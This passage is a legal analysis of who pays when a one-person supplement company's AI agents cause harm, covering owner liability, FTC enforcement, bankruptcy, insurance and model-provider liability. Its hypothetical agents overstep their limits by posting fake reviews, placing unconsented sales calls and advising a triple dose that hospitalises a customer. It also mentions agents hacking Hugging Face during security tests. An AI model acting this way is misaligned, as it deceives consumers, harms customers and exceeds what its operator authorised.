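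The support chats and sales calls carry more legal risk because the model provider receives each message during the conversation. If 20 of the 200 calls went to Californians and the voice supplier could use the recordings for itself, the claims could total $100,000, the same as the TCPA minimum for all 200 calls. A contract that bars the supplier from ever using the conversations would help more than one that allows it with permission, because a contract of the second kind did not get the case against Google dismissed. It is safer to tell people at the start that an outside company's AI will process the conversation, and to get their agreement before continuing.

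## Whether a company shields its sole owner, and who pays if the owner cannot

Dana's company is liable first for fines and damages from the agents' acts, but it may not have enough money to pay them. Suppose it has $40,000 in the bank. The people who received the 200 calls could claim $100,000 in total, so the customer in hospital and the regulators will want to know whether they can also collect from Dana's own savings and home.

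### What a company protects

A person who trades in their own name, called a sole proprietor in the United States and a sole trader in Britain, is not legally separate from the business. If Dana had sold the supplement that way, she would personally owe all the business's debts. A creditor who won in court could collect from her savings and, within limits that vary by state, her home.

Dana instead owns a single-member limited liability company, which is responsible for its own ordinary business debts. If the company can't pay its bottle supplier, the supplier can collect only from the company, unless Dana signed a personal guarantee, as MEDVi's founder did.

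The company does not protect Dana from liability for wrongs she took part in. A plumber who floods a kitchen is liable for the damage even if he works through a company he owns, because he did the careless work himself. American courts likewise hold managers and owners liable alongside the company for wrongs they commit, direct or join in, but not merely for owning it.

This exception is much wider in a firm with no staff. The owner of a company with fifty employees can usually say that she hired competent people and one of them was careless. Nobody else works at Dana's company, so if it was careless to let an untested support agent advise customers on doses, the carelessness was hers. Some judges would ask whether she personally owed the customer a duty, separate from the company's, and they are less willing to hold an individual liable for failing to act than for acting. But Dana chose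 the agent, connected it to customers and set no limits. Those are acts, so the customer has a reasonable claim against her.

Dana's liability for the calls is less certain. Many federal judges hold a company officer personally liable under the TCPA, the federal law on marketing calls, if the officer took part in the unlawful calls or authorised them. Dana opened the phone account, but she didn't know that the agent was calling people who had not agreed to be called.

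A court can also disregard the company, which lawyers call piercing the veil, if the owner has treated it as an extension of herself. Typical evidence is that she paid household bills from the company's account or left the company with far too little money for the risks it ran. Robert Thompson, a law professor, found in *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (1991) that American courts pierced the veil in about half of the reported cases about companies with one shareholder, compared with about 40 per cent overall. Most disputes never reach a reported decision, so the odds in an ordinary case are probably lower. An agent that can pay from both Dana's personal cards and the company's account could mix the two without her noticing, so she should keep her cards away from her agents.

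Leaving money in the company does not protect it from the owner's personal creditors. In *Olmstead v. FTC* (2010), two people behind a credit-card scam owed money to the FTC. Florida's Supreme Court held that a judge could order them to surrender their single-member companies.

### The FTC's test for individuals

The FTC can pursue an owner without piercing the veil. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington set out the test that federal courts in the western states use in *Federal Trade Commission v. Doxo, Inc* (2026). The FTC can obtain an injunction (a court order to stop or change some conduct) against an individual if the company's deception harmed customers and the individual either took part directly or had authority to control the company.

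To make the individual repay customers, the FTC must also prove that the person actually knew of the misrepresentation, was recklessly indifferent to whether it was true, or was aware of a high probability of fraud and deliberately avoided the truth. The Texas Bankers Association's *The Role of an Individual in the Violations of a Company* describes a 2025 appeal in which judges applied the same test to a part-owner under the federal telemarketing rule.

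Dana clearly had control, because she is the company's only officer and could have switched the agents off. A judge could therefore bar her personally from using fake reviews even if she knew nothing about them, so the dispute would be about money.

Dana did not know the reviews existed, which rules out actual knowledge. Deliberate avoidance would be hard to prove, since the FTC would have to show that she suspected fraud and chose not to look. The case would depend on whether an owner who never reads her agents' output is recklessly indifferent or only careless.

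The FTC could argue, much as it would when seeking a civil penalty for the reviews, that an owner who gives an agent a sales target and never reads its posts does not care whether they are true. It could also point out that no person was more involved than the owner, the firm's only human, and cite an older ruling, quoted by the judge in the Doxo case, that the extent of someone's involvement in a fraudulent scheme can be enough to prove knowledge.

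Dana had received no warnings, so Dana's best reply is that courts have usually found knowledge in people who had been in trouble before. In *FTC v. Hoyal* (2021), an appeals court upheld a finding against a manager of a deceptive mailing operation. According to the text on FindLaw, he had signed an earlier settlement, received cease-and-desist letters and known of inquiries from state attorneys general.

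Dana has the better argument for the first month. Carelessness is not recklessness, and a court that treated them as the same would in effect abolish the knowledge requirement for one-person firms. Her position would soon weaken, though, if customers complained about the reviews and the support agent sent polite replies and closed the tickets. Dana would then be unaware of the complaints only because she had arranged for software to receive them. After a few months, a judge could reasonably call her ignorance indifference.

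Executives of large companies face the same test. In 2025 a federal judge in Seattle held that two Amazon executives could be personally liable over the company's subscription practices. Orrick's *Amazon Ruling Marks New Era of Personal Liability for Execs* (2025) treats the decision as a warning to senior officers. Judges apply the test claim by claim. In January 2026 an appeals court upheld judgment against the payments company Corpay on all five of the FTC's claims, but against its chief executive on only four, according to Orrick's *Eleventh Circuit rules in favor of FTC against ‘deceptive’ company* (2026).

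### Directors in the UK

English law gives an ignorant owner more protection. In *Williams v Natural Life Health Foods* (1998), a small company gave careless financial forecasts to people who then lost money on a health-food shop. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the company's managing director and main owner was not personally liable because he had not personally taken on responsibility for the advice. That claim was for financial loss, whereas a claimant with a physical injury does not normally have to show that the defendant took on responsibility in this way. The customer in hospital would therefore have a stronger case against Dana than the shopkeepers had against the director.

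In *Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed* (2024), a company had sold clothes that infringed a trade mark. The company was liable whether or not anyone there knew of the infringement, but the UK Supreme Court held that its directors were liable only if they had known the facts that made the sales unlawful. An owner who never saw her AI agent's posts could likewise argue that she lacked this knowledge, unless she had deliberately avoided seeing them.

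Unlawful marketing is an exception, because a 2018 change in the law let the ICO fine directors up to £500,000 personally if their company's unlawful calls, texts or emails happened with their agreement or through their neglect. Neglect is far easier to prove than reckless indifference, and it describes Dana's conduct well. If a company becomes insolvent, a court can also ban an unfit director from running any company for up to 15 years.

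### Air AI and Doxo

The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025), filed that August, named Air AI, five related companies and three people. Customers paid $15,000 to $30,000 for a package of business coaching and software, or up to $100,000 for a licence to resell the company's "conversational AI". The FTC alleged that Air AI promised large earnings and full refunds but rarely honoured the refund guarantee, and that customers lost roughly $19 million, with some individuals losing as much as $250,000.

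Two of the three, Caleb Maddix and Ryan O'Donnell, were managing members of all six companies and could sign for their bank accounts. The third, Thomas Lancer, was a principal of Air AI with access to company credit cards. The FTC alleged that each man controlled or took part in the sales. It also alleged that the six companies operated as one business, with common owners, a shared address in what appeared to be a co-working space, and more than $23 million moving between their accounts. On that theory, each company is liable for what the others did. An owner who sets up a separate company for each product to limit her risk gains little if she moves money freely between them.

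The FTC and the defendants settled in March 2026 with a judgment of $18 million. The FTC suspended most of it because the company and its operators could not pay, and required a total of $50,000 from the whole group, about a quarter of a cent for each dollar customers allegedly lost. Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Trade Commission filed stipulated order for injunction against Air AI Technologies* (2026) reports that the money was due within 60 days and that the suspension depends on the defendants' sworn statements about their finances. The company and its operators also accepted a ban on selling business opportunities and may no longer make earnings claims without adequate evidence.

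Owners who still have assets lose more. In January 2026 the co-CEOs of another business-opportunity operation agreed to sell assets worth millions of dollars, including a house, to repay customers (National Law Review, *FTC Settles With Defendants Marketing Allegedly Deceptive Biz Opps*, 2026). A company's bankruptcy does not end a case against the people who ran it. In July the FTC settled with the last of three former officers of a bankrupt cryptocurrency lender, for more than $16 million in all (Orrick, *FTC resolves claims against final former crypto lending platform co-founders*, 2026).

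Doxo is an online bill-payment service that ran search advertisements under the names of utilities and other companies, most of which had no relationship with it. The FTC (2024) sued Doxo, its chief executive, Steve Shivers, and his co-founder, Roger Parks, alleging that both founders had known of the harm for years from internal surveys and tens of thousands of customer complaints. The founders disputed the allegation about what they had known.

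In May 2026 the judge found that Doxo had broken the federal law on online subscriptions, but left the founders' liability for trial. About 500 companies had complained to Doxo, and government agencies had contacted it 141 times. Shivers, one of the founders, said he had not known Doxo was misleading customers and had relied on another court's conclusion that customers would not be confused. Since this evidence did not settle the founders' liability without a trial, an owner who has received no complaints has a fair chance of winning on the question of what they knew.

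The Doxo case settled before trial. Under the settlement, which the FTC announced on August 17, 2026, the company must pay $2.1 million if the court approves, according to Orrick's *FTC announces proposed $2.1M settlement over allegedly misleading bill-payment advertisements and fees* (2026). The founders accepted personal restrictions on how they advertise bill-payment services, describe fees and charge for subscriptions, according to GRC Report's *Doxo to Pay $2.1 Million to Settle FTC Case Over Search Ads*. If they break those rules at any later company, they can face sanctions for disobeying a court order.

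### Limits on the FTC's power to recover money

In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a judge's order that a payday lender pay $1.27 billion, ending the FTC's usual way of recovering customers' money. When no specific rule covers a deception, the FTC must now bring two cases, one after the other, to recover that money. The Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) notes that the agency has only three years from the violation to begin.

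The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell-Led Bill Would Restore FTC Authority to Return Billions to Consumers* reports that refunds fell from $11.2 billion in the five years before the ruling to $2 billion in the five years after it. The drop is only a rough measure of the ruling's effect because a few very large cases can dominate such totals. The FTC can still win money from individuals in some cases. In late 2025, an appeals court upheld more than $7 million in sanctions against people who ran an illegal multilevel marketing scheme, according to Venable's *Advertising Law News and Analysis* (2025).

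*AMG* would make little difference to a case over the fake reviews, because they broke a specific rule. The triple-dose advice broke no such rule, and a chatbot's error hardly meets the requirement of dishonest or fraudulent conduct.

Six senators introduced the *Consumer Protection Remedies Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate on April 15. The bill would let a judge order refunds, restitution and the surrender of unjust profits, reaching back ten years, for a violation of any law the FTC enforces. Restitution would reduce the profits owed, so a defendant would not pay the same money twice. The bill would cover any case that begins after it becomes law, so it could apply to conduct from before then.

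The bill's sponsors say that the FTC's chairman agreed at a hearing that Congress should act quickly. Business groups have wanted a limit, and when Congress considered a similar bill in 2021, the US Chamber of Commerce asked it to keep the requirement of dishonest or fraudulent conduct so that honest mistakes would not lead to large repayments. The 2026 Senate bill has no such requirement. House Democrats reintroduced their own version in July. An earlier version passed the House with support from both parties, according to the Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Menendez, Clarke Reintroduce Legislation to Restore FTC Authority* (2026). Any bill not passed by the end of this Congress in January 2027 will have to start again.

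### Bankruptcy

Suppose Dana's company goes bankrupt with $40,000 and faces claims of $200,000 from the customer in hospital, $100,000 from the people it called and $20,000 from suppliers. If the court ranks these debts equally, each creditor gets 12.5 cents on the dollar before costs, and the customer receives $25,000. Regulators' penalties rank behind ordinary debts, so the FTC would get nothing. The customer, a health insurer or, in Britain, the National Health Service pays the rest of the hospital bill. Buyers who paid by card may do better, since they can ask their bank to reverse the payment, and the payment processor usually bears the loss if the seller has no money.

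The customer could recover more if Dana is also personally liable, but she can file for bankruptcy herself. In Chapter 7, the simplest form, a person hands over whatever assets the law does not protect, and the court then cancels most of the remaining debts, though Congress has excluded some.

| Debt, if Dana owes it personally | Does Chapter 7 cancel it? |
|---|---|
| Supplier's invoice that she guaranteed | Yes |
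| Damages for the customer's injury, based on carelessness | Yes |
| Awards to the people called | Probably, unless she meant to harm them |
| Civil penalty owed to the FTC or a state | No |
| Refunds to buyers whom the fake reviews misled | No, if the company obtained the money by fraud |

Injured customers fare worst under American bankruptcy law. English law protects them better, because damages for personal injury survive bankruptcy unless the court orders otherwise. Debts from fraud survive in both countries. An American owner can escape some civil penalties by choosing Chapter 13 and completing a repayment plan over several years.

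The fraud in the last row of the table need not be the debtor's own. In *Bartenwerfer v. Buckley* (2023), David and Kate Bartenwerfer renovated and sold a house in San Francisco as business partners. David hid defects from the buyer, who won more than $200,000. Kate knew nothing about the deception and tried to cancel her debt through bankruptcy. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously against her. Under the statute, bankruptcy does not cancel debts for money "obtained by" fraud, and the statute does not say whose fraud it must be. Kate owed the debt under California law because she was David's partner.

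Under *Bartenwerfer*, Dana could not escape a fraud debt merely because she was personally honest. But someone must still have committed fraud, which normally requires a person who knew that a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. David Bartenwerfer knew about the defects, whereas no human at Dana's company knew about the reviews. Dana must also owe the debt herself. A partner automatically owes the partnership's debts, but the owner of a limited liability company does not owe the company's.

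Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, wrote separately that the decision concerned fraud by a debtor's agent or partner, and did not settle what happens when the fraudster has no such relationship to the debtor. Software is not an agent in that legal sense. If a court treats Dana's marketing agent as her instrument, it has to decide whether she herself had the state of mind that fraud requires. A finding that she was recklessly indifferent would make her personally liable to repay customers, and that debt would probably survive bankruptcy. Without that finding, she would probably avoid both outcomes.

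### Insurance

A small shop's general liability policy would normally have covered only one of Dana's five problems, the customer's injury. Standard American policies exclude unlawful marketing calls and emails. They rarely cover regulators' fines or false advertising, and privacy claims usually need a separate cyber policy.

Insurance coverage for the injury claim is now doubtful too. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add optional AI exclusions to general liability policies, using clauses from Verisk, which drafts the standard wording that many American insurers use. The broadest excludes injury, property damage and advertising claims arising from generative AI, and a narrower one excludes only the advertising claims. For policies that cover directors and professional advice, W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, has drafted what it calls an absolute exclusion, which applies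 to any actual or alleged use of AI.

The broad Verisk clause would give Dana's insurer good grounds to refuse the claim, because the customer took the triple dose on a chatbot's advice. Dana could reply that the pills, which her policy covers, caused the injury. Courts usually read unclear exclusions narrowly, so she might win. Before her next renewal, she should check whether the insurer has added the clause, since a small business may not notice a new page in a long policy.

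Specialist insurers have begun to sell the missing cover. Since 2025, Armilla, a company that assesses AI systems, has offered a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays when a chatbot or similar tool performs worse than its initial tests predicted. Such cover requires a tested system, and Dana did not test hers. A provider's promise to pay its customers' legal costs would not help her either, because these promises usually cover only copyright claims.

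### Owners with little to lose

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that people who cannot pay for the harm they cause take too little care. Suppose an owner spends *x* on precautions, and the probability of an accident that causes harm *h* is then *p(x)*. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)h*. An owner whose assets *a* are smaller than *h* can lose only *a*, so she minimises *x + p(x)a* and spends less.

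Suppose Dana can pay a pharmacist $3,000 a year to check the support agent's answers, and this reduces the yearly chance of a $500,000 injury from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The check prevents $5,000 of expected harm a year, so it is worth doing. But if Dana can lose only $40,000, the check reduces her own expected loss by just $400 a year, so she skips it.

The liability rule affects how much an owner must have at stake before a precaution is worth buying. Under strict liability, Dana pays for an injury whether or not she bought the check, so the check is worthwhile for her only if she has at least $300,000 to lose. Under negligence, buying the check frees her from liability, so she avoids the whole 2 per cent risk and needs only $150,000 at stake. Shavell found that this difference holds in general, which is a reason to be cautious about imposing strict liability on very small operators.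 A drawback of negligence is that the victim has to prove carelessness.

Company law makes the problem worse by letting owners choose how much to put at risk. Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991) that shareholders pay for injuries their company cannot cover. In a one-person firm, the owner must already pay for many of these injuries, because owners are liable for their own carelessness. Neither rule helps the injured person if the owner has no money. AI agents make such owners more common, since a person with a few hundred dollars can now reach as many customers as a firm with a sales department.

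### Compulsory insurance and bonds

Lawmakers could require operators to show, before they start, that they can pay damages. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed requiring operators of high-risk AI systems to carry liability insurance, and capping their liability at €2 million for death or injury. A supplement shop's chatbot would probably not have counted as high-risk. The European Commission left compulsory insurance out of its own 2022 proposal on AI liability, which it withdrew in 2025.

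American states already require bonds from some small sellers. California requires many telephone sales businesses to post a $100,000 bond, and Florida requires a $50,000 bond. California's amount happens to equal the minimum that the recipients of Dana's 200 calls could claim. If the seller does not pay customers what it owes them, the company that issued the bond pays them up to that limit and then claims the money back from the seller. A bond therefore gives an owner more reason to be careful than insurance does, provided that she has something to lose.

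Compulsory insurance has a more doubtful effect on care. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance as Solutions to the Judgment-Proof Problem* (2005), Shavell showed that compulsory insurance works well when the insurer can observe precautions and charge careless customers more. Otherwise, a fully insured owner has even less reason to take care than an uninsured one who might lose her savings. Precautions may be easier to observe with AI agents than with most risks, since an insurer could require tests and read the logs. But a change of model or a new line in the instructions can suddenly alter an agent's behaviour, and an insurer that checks once a year could miss the change for months.

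Insurers have their own objections to compulsory cover, because they have few past claims to help them set a price. Thousands of small firms also run on the same few models, so one faulty update could produce thousands of claims in a week. Insurers can bear a large loss from one customer more easily than many losses at once from the same cause. Policies also exclude deliberate wrongs, so compulsory cover would pay a customer injured by accident but not people whom an owner had set out to cheat.

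The cost of required insurance would fall hardest on new businesses. If a policy costs $2,000 a year, a company like Dana's can probably afford it, but someone testing an idea with $500 cannot, and most such tests harm nobody. A lawmaker could limit the requirement to agents that advise on health, handle sensitive data or place calls, which would still cover Dana. Enforcement is harder to fix. American states have required car insurance for decades and can check it against number plates, yet about one driver in seven has none. Agents have no equivalent of a number plate, and until some form of registration ties each one to a business, only careful owners are likely to buy insurance.

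## When the model provider answers for what the operator's agents did

Dana's company has $40,000 and the customer in hospital has a $200,000 claim, so the customer's lawyer will look for someone else to sue. The model provider is the obvious choice because it trained the model that recommended the triple dose and can afford to pay.

American law has no general rule that makes a supplier liable for what its customers do. A claimant must show that the provider either broke the law itself or helped Dana's company in a way that a particular rule forbids. Most of these rules depend on what the provider knew. Suppose the provider's computers processed every message Dana's agents sent, but no employee read them and nobody had complained about her account.

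### False claims by the provider

Section 5 covers a provider's advertising just as it covers Dana's. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) reports that the FTC has cut back on policing what AI products can do but still pursues companies that make false claims about them. The FTC alleged that one such company, Workado, advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text for use on everyday writing such as blog posts, although it had trained the underlying model mainly on academic text. Three other firms sold an "Active Listening" service that they said targeted advertisements using conversations picked up by people's smart devices. According to the FTC, the service did not listen to anyone, and customers were paying a large markup for email lists. The biggest of the three agreed to pay $880,000.

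A model's wrong answer is not in itself a false claim by the provider. Under a policy statement that the FTC proposed on July 1, 2026, deliberately steering answers towards an undisclosed aim would normally be deceptive, but errors caused by the limits of the technology would not (Inside Privacy, 2026). DiResta adds that a company can also deceive people by misstating how often its model is wrong, and that a correction buried in the terms of service would not protect the company.

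The triple-dose advice was an error, and the error alone would not mean the provider broke Section 5. The provider would have broken it if, for example, it had advertised, without evidence, that the model could safely answer health questions unsupervised. Even then, the FTC would be acting mainly for business customers like Dana, who relied on the advertising, rather than for the customer in hospital, who never saw it.

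Public safety promises count as claims too. AI developers agreed to voluntary safety commitments at the White House in September 2026, and Zweifel-Keegan notes that the FTC can act against a company that breaks them. On October 14, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*).

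### Rytr and the means to deceive

A company can also break Section 5 by giving others the means to deceive, a doctrine lawyers call "means and instrumentalities". It comes from *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922), about a clothing company that falsely labelled its goods as wool. The retailers it sold to knew the truth, but the Supreme Court still held the company responsible for misleading shoppers.

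In September 2024 the FTC applied this doctrine to generative AI in a case against Rytr, a writing service with more than 40 tools for drafting things like emails, song lyrics and job descriptions. One tool, "Testimonial & Review", produced a customer review from a product title or a few keywords. For $29 a month a subscriber could generate as many reviews as they liked.

The FTC alleged that reviews generated by Rytr's tool contained specific details the user had never supplied, so anyone who posted them would almost certainly be publishing something false. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* reports that the FTC also alleged some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. The agency claimed that Rytr had supplied the means to deceive, and that offering the tool was unfair. Rytr settled, and the final order, dated December 16,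 2024, banned it from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials.

Two commissioners dissented. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), Ferguson accepted that a supplier can be liable without making a false statement to consumers. The FTC had for decades pursued makers of the punch boards that shops used in illegal lotteries. But a punch board had no honest purpose, whereas Rytr's tool could help a customer write a genuine review. Ferguson argued that the supplier of such a tool is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the person it supplies will use it to break the law. He cited *Waltham Watch v. FTC* (1963), in which a clockmaker licensed its trademark to a company, knew that the company was using it to mislead buyers, and did nothing.

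Ferguson wrote that without a knowledge requirement, the FTC could pursue the makers of "pencils, paper, printers, computers, smartphones, word processors" and much else. He also objected on free speech grounds, since the same theory would let the agency ban Microsoft Word because someone might use it to write a fake review. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) objected to using settlements to win orders that a court would probably refuse.

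By the end of 2025 Ferguson was chairman, and the White House's AI Action Plan had told the FTC to review past orders that might "unduly burden AI innovation". On December 22, 2025, he and Mark Meador, the only other commissioner, set the Rytr order aside with the company's consent. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, they list three situations in which a supplier can be liable for providing the means to deceive:

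- it gives sellers deceptive marketing material
- its product is inherently deceptive
- it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break Section 5

The commissioners found that the 2024 complaint fit none of them. The agency had not alleged that Rytr itself wrote deceptive material, the tool had an honest use, and nothing showed that Rytr knew of any fake review posted by a subscriber. The unfairness claim failed because the agency had not shown that the tool was likely to injure consumers or that any injury outweighed the tool's benefits.

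The commissioners were right that the evidence was thin, because the FTC had not identified any published fake review that came from Rytr. They are less convincing about what Rytr had reason to know. Its records showed how many reviews each subscriber had generated, and an honest customer does not need ten thousand. The comparison with pencils also fails, because a company that runs a model processes every request and can at least count them, while a pencil maker never sees what its customers write.

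Dana's provider sells a general-purpose model, which is not inherently deceptive, and it had no reason to single out her account. The argument that the provider supplied deceptive material is harder to dismiss. Rytr's subscribers had asked for reviews, so the FTC could treat the text as theirs. But nobody at Dana's company asked for reviews, and the model produced both the plan and the text. The Rytr decision doesn't settle whether text that no human requested belongs to the operator or to the provider.

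### The FTC's inquiry into AI companies

Nine months after clearing Rytr, the FTC opened an inquiry into the largest AI companies. On September 30, 2026, a senior official said the agency would demand information and testimony from Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Ferguson was concerned about the companies before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code, but the hack made the matter more urgent.

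The FTC sent formal demands to Anthropic and OpenAI on October 14, and a spokesperson confirmed them, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Curi reports that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC plans to question senior executives and to send demands to outside AI organisations later. A demand for documents comes before any accusation, and the FTC may never bring a case.

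The inquiry is legally consistent with the Rytr decision. Rytr's subscribers, rather than Rytr itself, would have deceived any shoppers, but in the Hugging Face incident OpenAI was running the agents itself, so it was the operator. Ferguson had suggested a few days earlier that developers who instruct agents in security tests should be liable if those tests end in hacking. The demands for marketing materials and privacy policies concern the companies' own statements, which the FTC never stopped policing.

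Ferguson's attitude has changed more than his legal theory. In the Rytr dissent he called FTC action on AI premature and urged the agency "to stay our hand". Two years later he is preparing to question executives about incidents that have so far hurt few consumers.

The risk for Dana's provider is that the FTC goes further and argues that selling a model that deceives people without being asked to is unfair. The FTC would have to meet the unfairness test that its Rytr complaint failed. A customer in hospital is better evidence of injury than anything it had against Rytr, but a general-purpose model also has much larger benefits than a review generator.

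### Assisting unlawful calls

The FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule requires written consent for sales calls that use a prerecorded voice, and the agency says this covers AI-generated voices. Unlike Section 5, the rule expressly covers companies that give "substantial assistance or support" to a seller or telemarketer while knowing, or consciously avoiding knowing, that the seller or telemarketer is breaking the rule's main provisions. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, the same as for fake reviews.

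The FTC has used this provision against phone companies. In its first consumer-protection case against an internet phone provider, it accused Globex Telecom of carrying calls for a company selling bogus credit-card debt relief. Globex and its associates agreed in 2020 to pay $2.1 million.

Dana's 200 calls broke the rule, and the model that wrote the sales talk gave them substantial help. But the provider did not know about the calls and had received no warning about them. Phone companies receive such warnings more often, because an industry group traces suspicious calls back through the networks and notifies the companies that carried them. Dana's phone carrier therefore faces more legal risk than her model provider. That would change if the provider's abuse filters had flagged her sales agent for cold-calling and its staff had ignored the alert.

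People who received the calls would have even more trouble suing the provider under the TCPA, which covers those who make a call. The FCC asks whether a technology supplier was so involved in placing a call that it effectively made it, and supplying the words is probably not enough.

### Aiding and abetting

In *Central Bank of Denver v. First Interstate Bank* (1994), the Supreme Court held that courts should not assume Congress made people liable for aiding and abetting when a statute doesn't mention it. Neither Section 5 nor the TCPA mentions it. The FTC has told Congress that it uses the means-and-instrumentalities doctrine as an alternative. A private claimant would have to rely on state law, under which a helper is usually liable if it knows the other person's conduct is wrongful and gives substantial assistance.

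The leading account of the test for aiding and abetting is the Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). In 2017 an ISIS gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under an antiterrorism statute, alleging that the companies knew ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms and did too little to stop it. The justices unanimously rejected the claim, holding that aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". They found no duty requiring the companies to cut off customers after discovering illicit use.

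Courts decide whether help was substantial by weighing six factors from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983). The factors give a mixed result for the 40 fake reviews.

| Factor | Dana's provider |
|---|---|
| Nature of the wrong | Deception in writing, which is exactly what a language model can supply |
| Amount of help | Very large, since the model wrote every review |
| Presence at the time | The provider's computers were running, but no employee was watching |
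| Relation to the wrongdoer | Ordinary customer on standard terms |
| State of mind | Knew nothing of the reviews |
| Duration | One month |

Dana's provider supplied the false words, whereas the social-media companies treated ISIS's posts like everyone else's. This difference helps the claimant somewhat, because judges consider help and knowledge together, and a great deal of one can partly make up for a lack of the other, but no amount of help can make up for having no knowledge at all. The claimant also has to show that Dana's company committed a wrong the provider could have aided. If the alleged wrong is fraud, the company may not have committed it, since no human there knew about the reviews.

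A newer ruling, *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (March 25, 2026), is more favourable to suppliers. Record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 160,000 notices about subscribers sharing music illegally, and a jury awarded the companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court unanimously held that Cox was not liable. According to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*, a provider is now liable for its users' infringement only if it "intended that the provided service be used for infringement". The copyright owner must show that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it.

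Ochoa (2026) explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that for more than fifty years, appeals courts had held a company liable if it knew of infringement and materially contributed to it. Seven justices appear to have rejected that standard. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson would have kept it but still ruled for Cox.

*Cox* is a copyright decision and doesn't change the FTC's rules, but Ochoa expects defendants in trademark cases to cite it, and AI providers accused of helping to deceive consumers will surely cite it too. Cox won even though it had been warned about specific customers, whereas Ferguson would hold a supplier liable if it had reason to know what its customer was doing. If judges applied the *Cox* test to consumer law, a provider could ignore many complaints about Dana's reviews without being liable, as long as it had not encouraged the reviews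 and had sold her the same model as everyone else. A company selling an agent advertised for writing five-star reviews would still be liable.

### The provider as the operator's legal agent

A company that supplies software can be a legal agent, even though the software itself cannot. Derek Mobley has made this argument against Workday, which sells hiring software. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and was rejected every time, and he alleges that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

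Agency usually makes the principal liable for what the agent does, but Mobley's case uses it to hold the agent liable. American employment-discrimination statutes define an employer to include its agents, so if Workday is the employers' agent, it owes applicants the same duties the employers do. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the claim. She reasoned that employers had allegedly handed Workday the job of rejecting candidates, which they would traditionally do themselves, and that its software did more than mechanically apply their criteria. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants over 40 across the country. Both rulings were preliminary and did not decide whether Workday is the employers' agent or whether its tools discriminate.

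Dana has also handed over jobs that a business would normally do itself, including sales and customer support. But she gave them to software she assembled, and her provider sold her access to a model without agreeing to run any part of her business. Consumer statutes also lack the definition that helped Mobley. Even if the provider were her legal agent, it would at most be liable to third parties for its own carelessness, and they can sue over that without proving agency.

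The theory fits a platform like Polsia better, because Polsia designs the agents and runs them for its customers. A platform that handles customer complaints for a thousand shops does something close to what Workday allegedly did for employers.

### Negligence

The customer in hospital has a better claim in negligence than under any of the rules on helping. She must show that the provider owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness contributed to her injury. She does not have to show that it knew about Dana. People who only lost money because of the fake reviews could rarely sue for negligence, since American courts generally don't allow such claims between strangers for purely financial losses.

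Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely under current law to hold AI makers strictly liable if they see the technology as socially useful. A claimant would therefore have to show that the company was at fault in how it tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its model, which is difficult without an agreed standard of reasonable practice. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said claimants may not need to explain the model's inner workings. If a self-driving car runs a red light, for example, a court can infer that something was wrong with it.

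The hospitalised customer could make a similar argument, because a system that tells someone to take three times the dose on the label has failed in an obvious way. The provider's best reply is that it did not build the support agent, and that Dana never gave the agent the label, tested it with questions about doses or told it to refuse them. If the case were in California, AB 316 would stop both the provider and Dana from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but the provider could still blame Dana.

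Warnings also help providers. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had taken care to reduce errors and had repeatedly warned users about them. The journalist had seen those warnings and quickly found that the claim was false. Dana had also agreed to terms that contained warnings, but her customer saw only a chat window on a supplement website.

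If a jury found both Dana's company and the provider at fault, the amount the provider owed would depend on the state. Suppose the damages were $200,000 and the jury assigned 80 per cent of the fault to Dana's company and 20 per cent to the provider. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the provider would owe $40,000. In a state with full joint liability, the customer could collect the whole $200,000 from the provider. The provider could then try to recover $160,000 from Dana's company, which has $40,000 in the bank.

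### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from being treated as the publisher or speaker of information provided by someone else. The site where Dana's agent posted the fake reviews would therefore normally not be liable for them.

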